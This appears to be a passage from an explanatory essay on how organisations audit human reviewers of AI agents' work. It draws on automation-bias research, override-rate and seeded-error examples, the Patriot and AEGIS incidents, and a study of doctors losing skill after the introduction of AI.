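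The experiments on training support their doubts. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and most still followed many of its bad instructions. An inspector would also struggle to establish how aware a reviewer was when she approved an application. The inspector could much more easily find out how many minutes she had for each one, whether anyone had the power to stop the system, and how she did on cases with known errors.

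### Auditing the reviewers

The two measures in Singapore's framework are easy to collect, because the software already records each decision and when the reviewer made it. IMDA says that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and that a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Either pattern could also have an innocent explanation.

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 proposals, from different agents:

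| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals she rejects | 18 | 20 |
| Right proposals she rejects | 5 | 3 |
| Override rate | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Errors she approves | 2 | 80 |

A manager who saw only the override rates would think the reviewers were doing equally well. A falling rate could mean that the agent has improved, that the reviewer has stopped reading, or both.

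Response times have a similar problem. An experienced supervisor may need only ten seconds for a routine invoice, while a colleague who takes five minutes may have been away from their desk. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking instead at how a reviewer's behaviour changes. The more worrying signs are that she spends no longer on complicated work than on simple work, or that she stops asking for further information when more is at stake.

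Comparing a reviewer with her colleagues can be misleading. If nearly everyone on a team approves proposals unread, a search for outliers would pick out the best reviewer, because the one person who reads the proposals will have an unusually high override rate and unusually long response times.

The measures become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate them, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a manager expects an override rate of at least 3%, a reviewer can reject a few harmless drafts each week. If every review must last two minutes, she can leave the window open while she answers email. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. It makes more sense to use the figures to decide where to look more closely than to score individuals.

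A closer look means having a second person check the work again. A random sample of 100 proposals that Reviewer A had approved would contain 0.2 errors on average, while a sample from Reviewer B would contain about eight. The second person shouldn't know what the first decided, so the sample should include some rejected proposals too. She also needs the requester's note on what the job was for, or both reviewers may accept the same misreading.

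Seeded errors measure more directly how many mistakes a reviewer catches, but one person will see only a few of them. If she catches 14 out of 20, the best estimate of her catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Results for a whole team would be more precise. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Reviewers would have less reason to game a test with those consequences than one that affected their pay.

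### What reviewers answer for

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe another experiment with a flight simulation and an imperfect aid, which tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, but those accountable for something narrower, such as response speed, didn't show the same benefit. A bank that wants accurate decisions therefore has to hold its staff accountable for accuracy and accept that they will clear fewer files.

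This result is compatible with the warning about moral crumple zones because the students could see the instruments that would have corrected the aid, and accountability gave them a reason to look. Accountability can't help a reviewer who lacks the time or information to find the mistake, and it may lead her to protect herself by rejecting good work. It is fair to hold her responsible for how she checked, but whoever decided how the agent would operate should answer for whether a proper check was possible. The Government of Canada requires each agent to have a designated human owner, who remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions.

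### The Patriot and AEGIS crews

An organisation's habits can also outweigh what its staff learn in training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's use of the Patriot air defence system with the US Navy's use of a similar system, AEGIS. Both systems can identify and engage targets largely automatically. The Army relied more on the automation, while the Navy put more emphasis on the crew's judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

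Two organisations with comparable technology can thus supervise it very differently. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results came from supervision, because Patriot crews on land and AEGIS crews at sea faced different conditions, and there have been few such incidents to compare.

The Navy's approach didn't prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An organisation that teaches reviewers to question an agent therefore also has to teach them to check their own impressions against the evidence.

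### Keeping the skill to disagree

Training reviewers to catch errors helps only while they still know the work. IMDA points out that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks from which new staff usually learn. In ten years, a company's accounts supervisors could be people who have never processed an invoice.

Experienced people may lose skill too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

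The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they reviewed an AI's output. Still, a doctor who overlooks more growths on her own is probably less able to notice one the AI has overlooked.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Reviewers can combine this with the manual comparisons that the Government of Canada suggests. If a supervisor prepares 20 of the month's 1,000 invoices herself before she sees the agent's versions, she stays in practice and gets an independent standard for judging the agent. If she and the agent disagree about which invoices to include, the agent may have misread the request. At ten minutes each, preparing the 20 invoices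 would take her a little over three hours a month.

Twenty invoices may not be enough to preserve her skill, though. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they were still doing many colonoscopies without AI.
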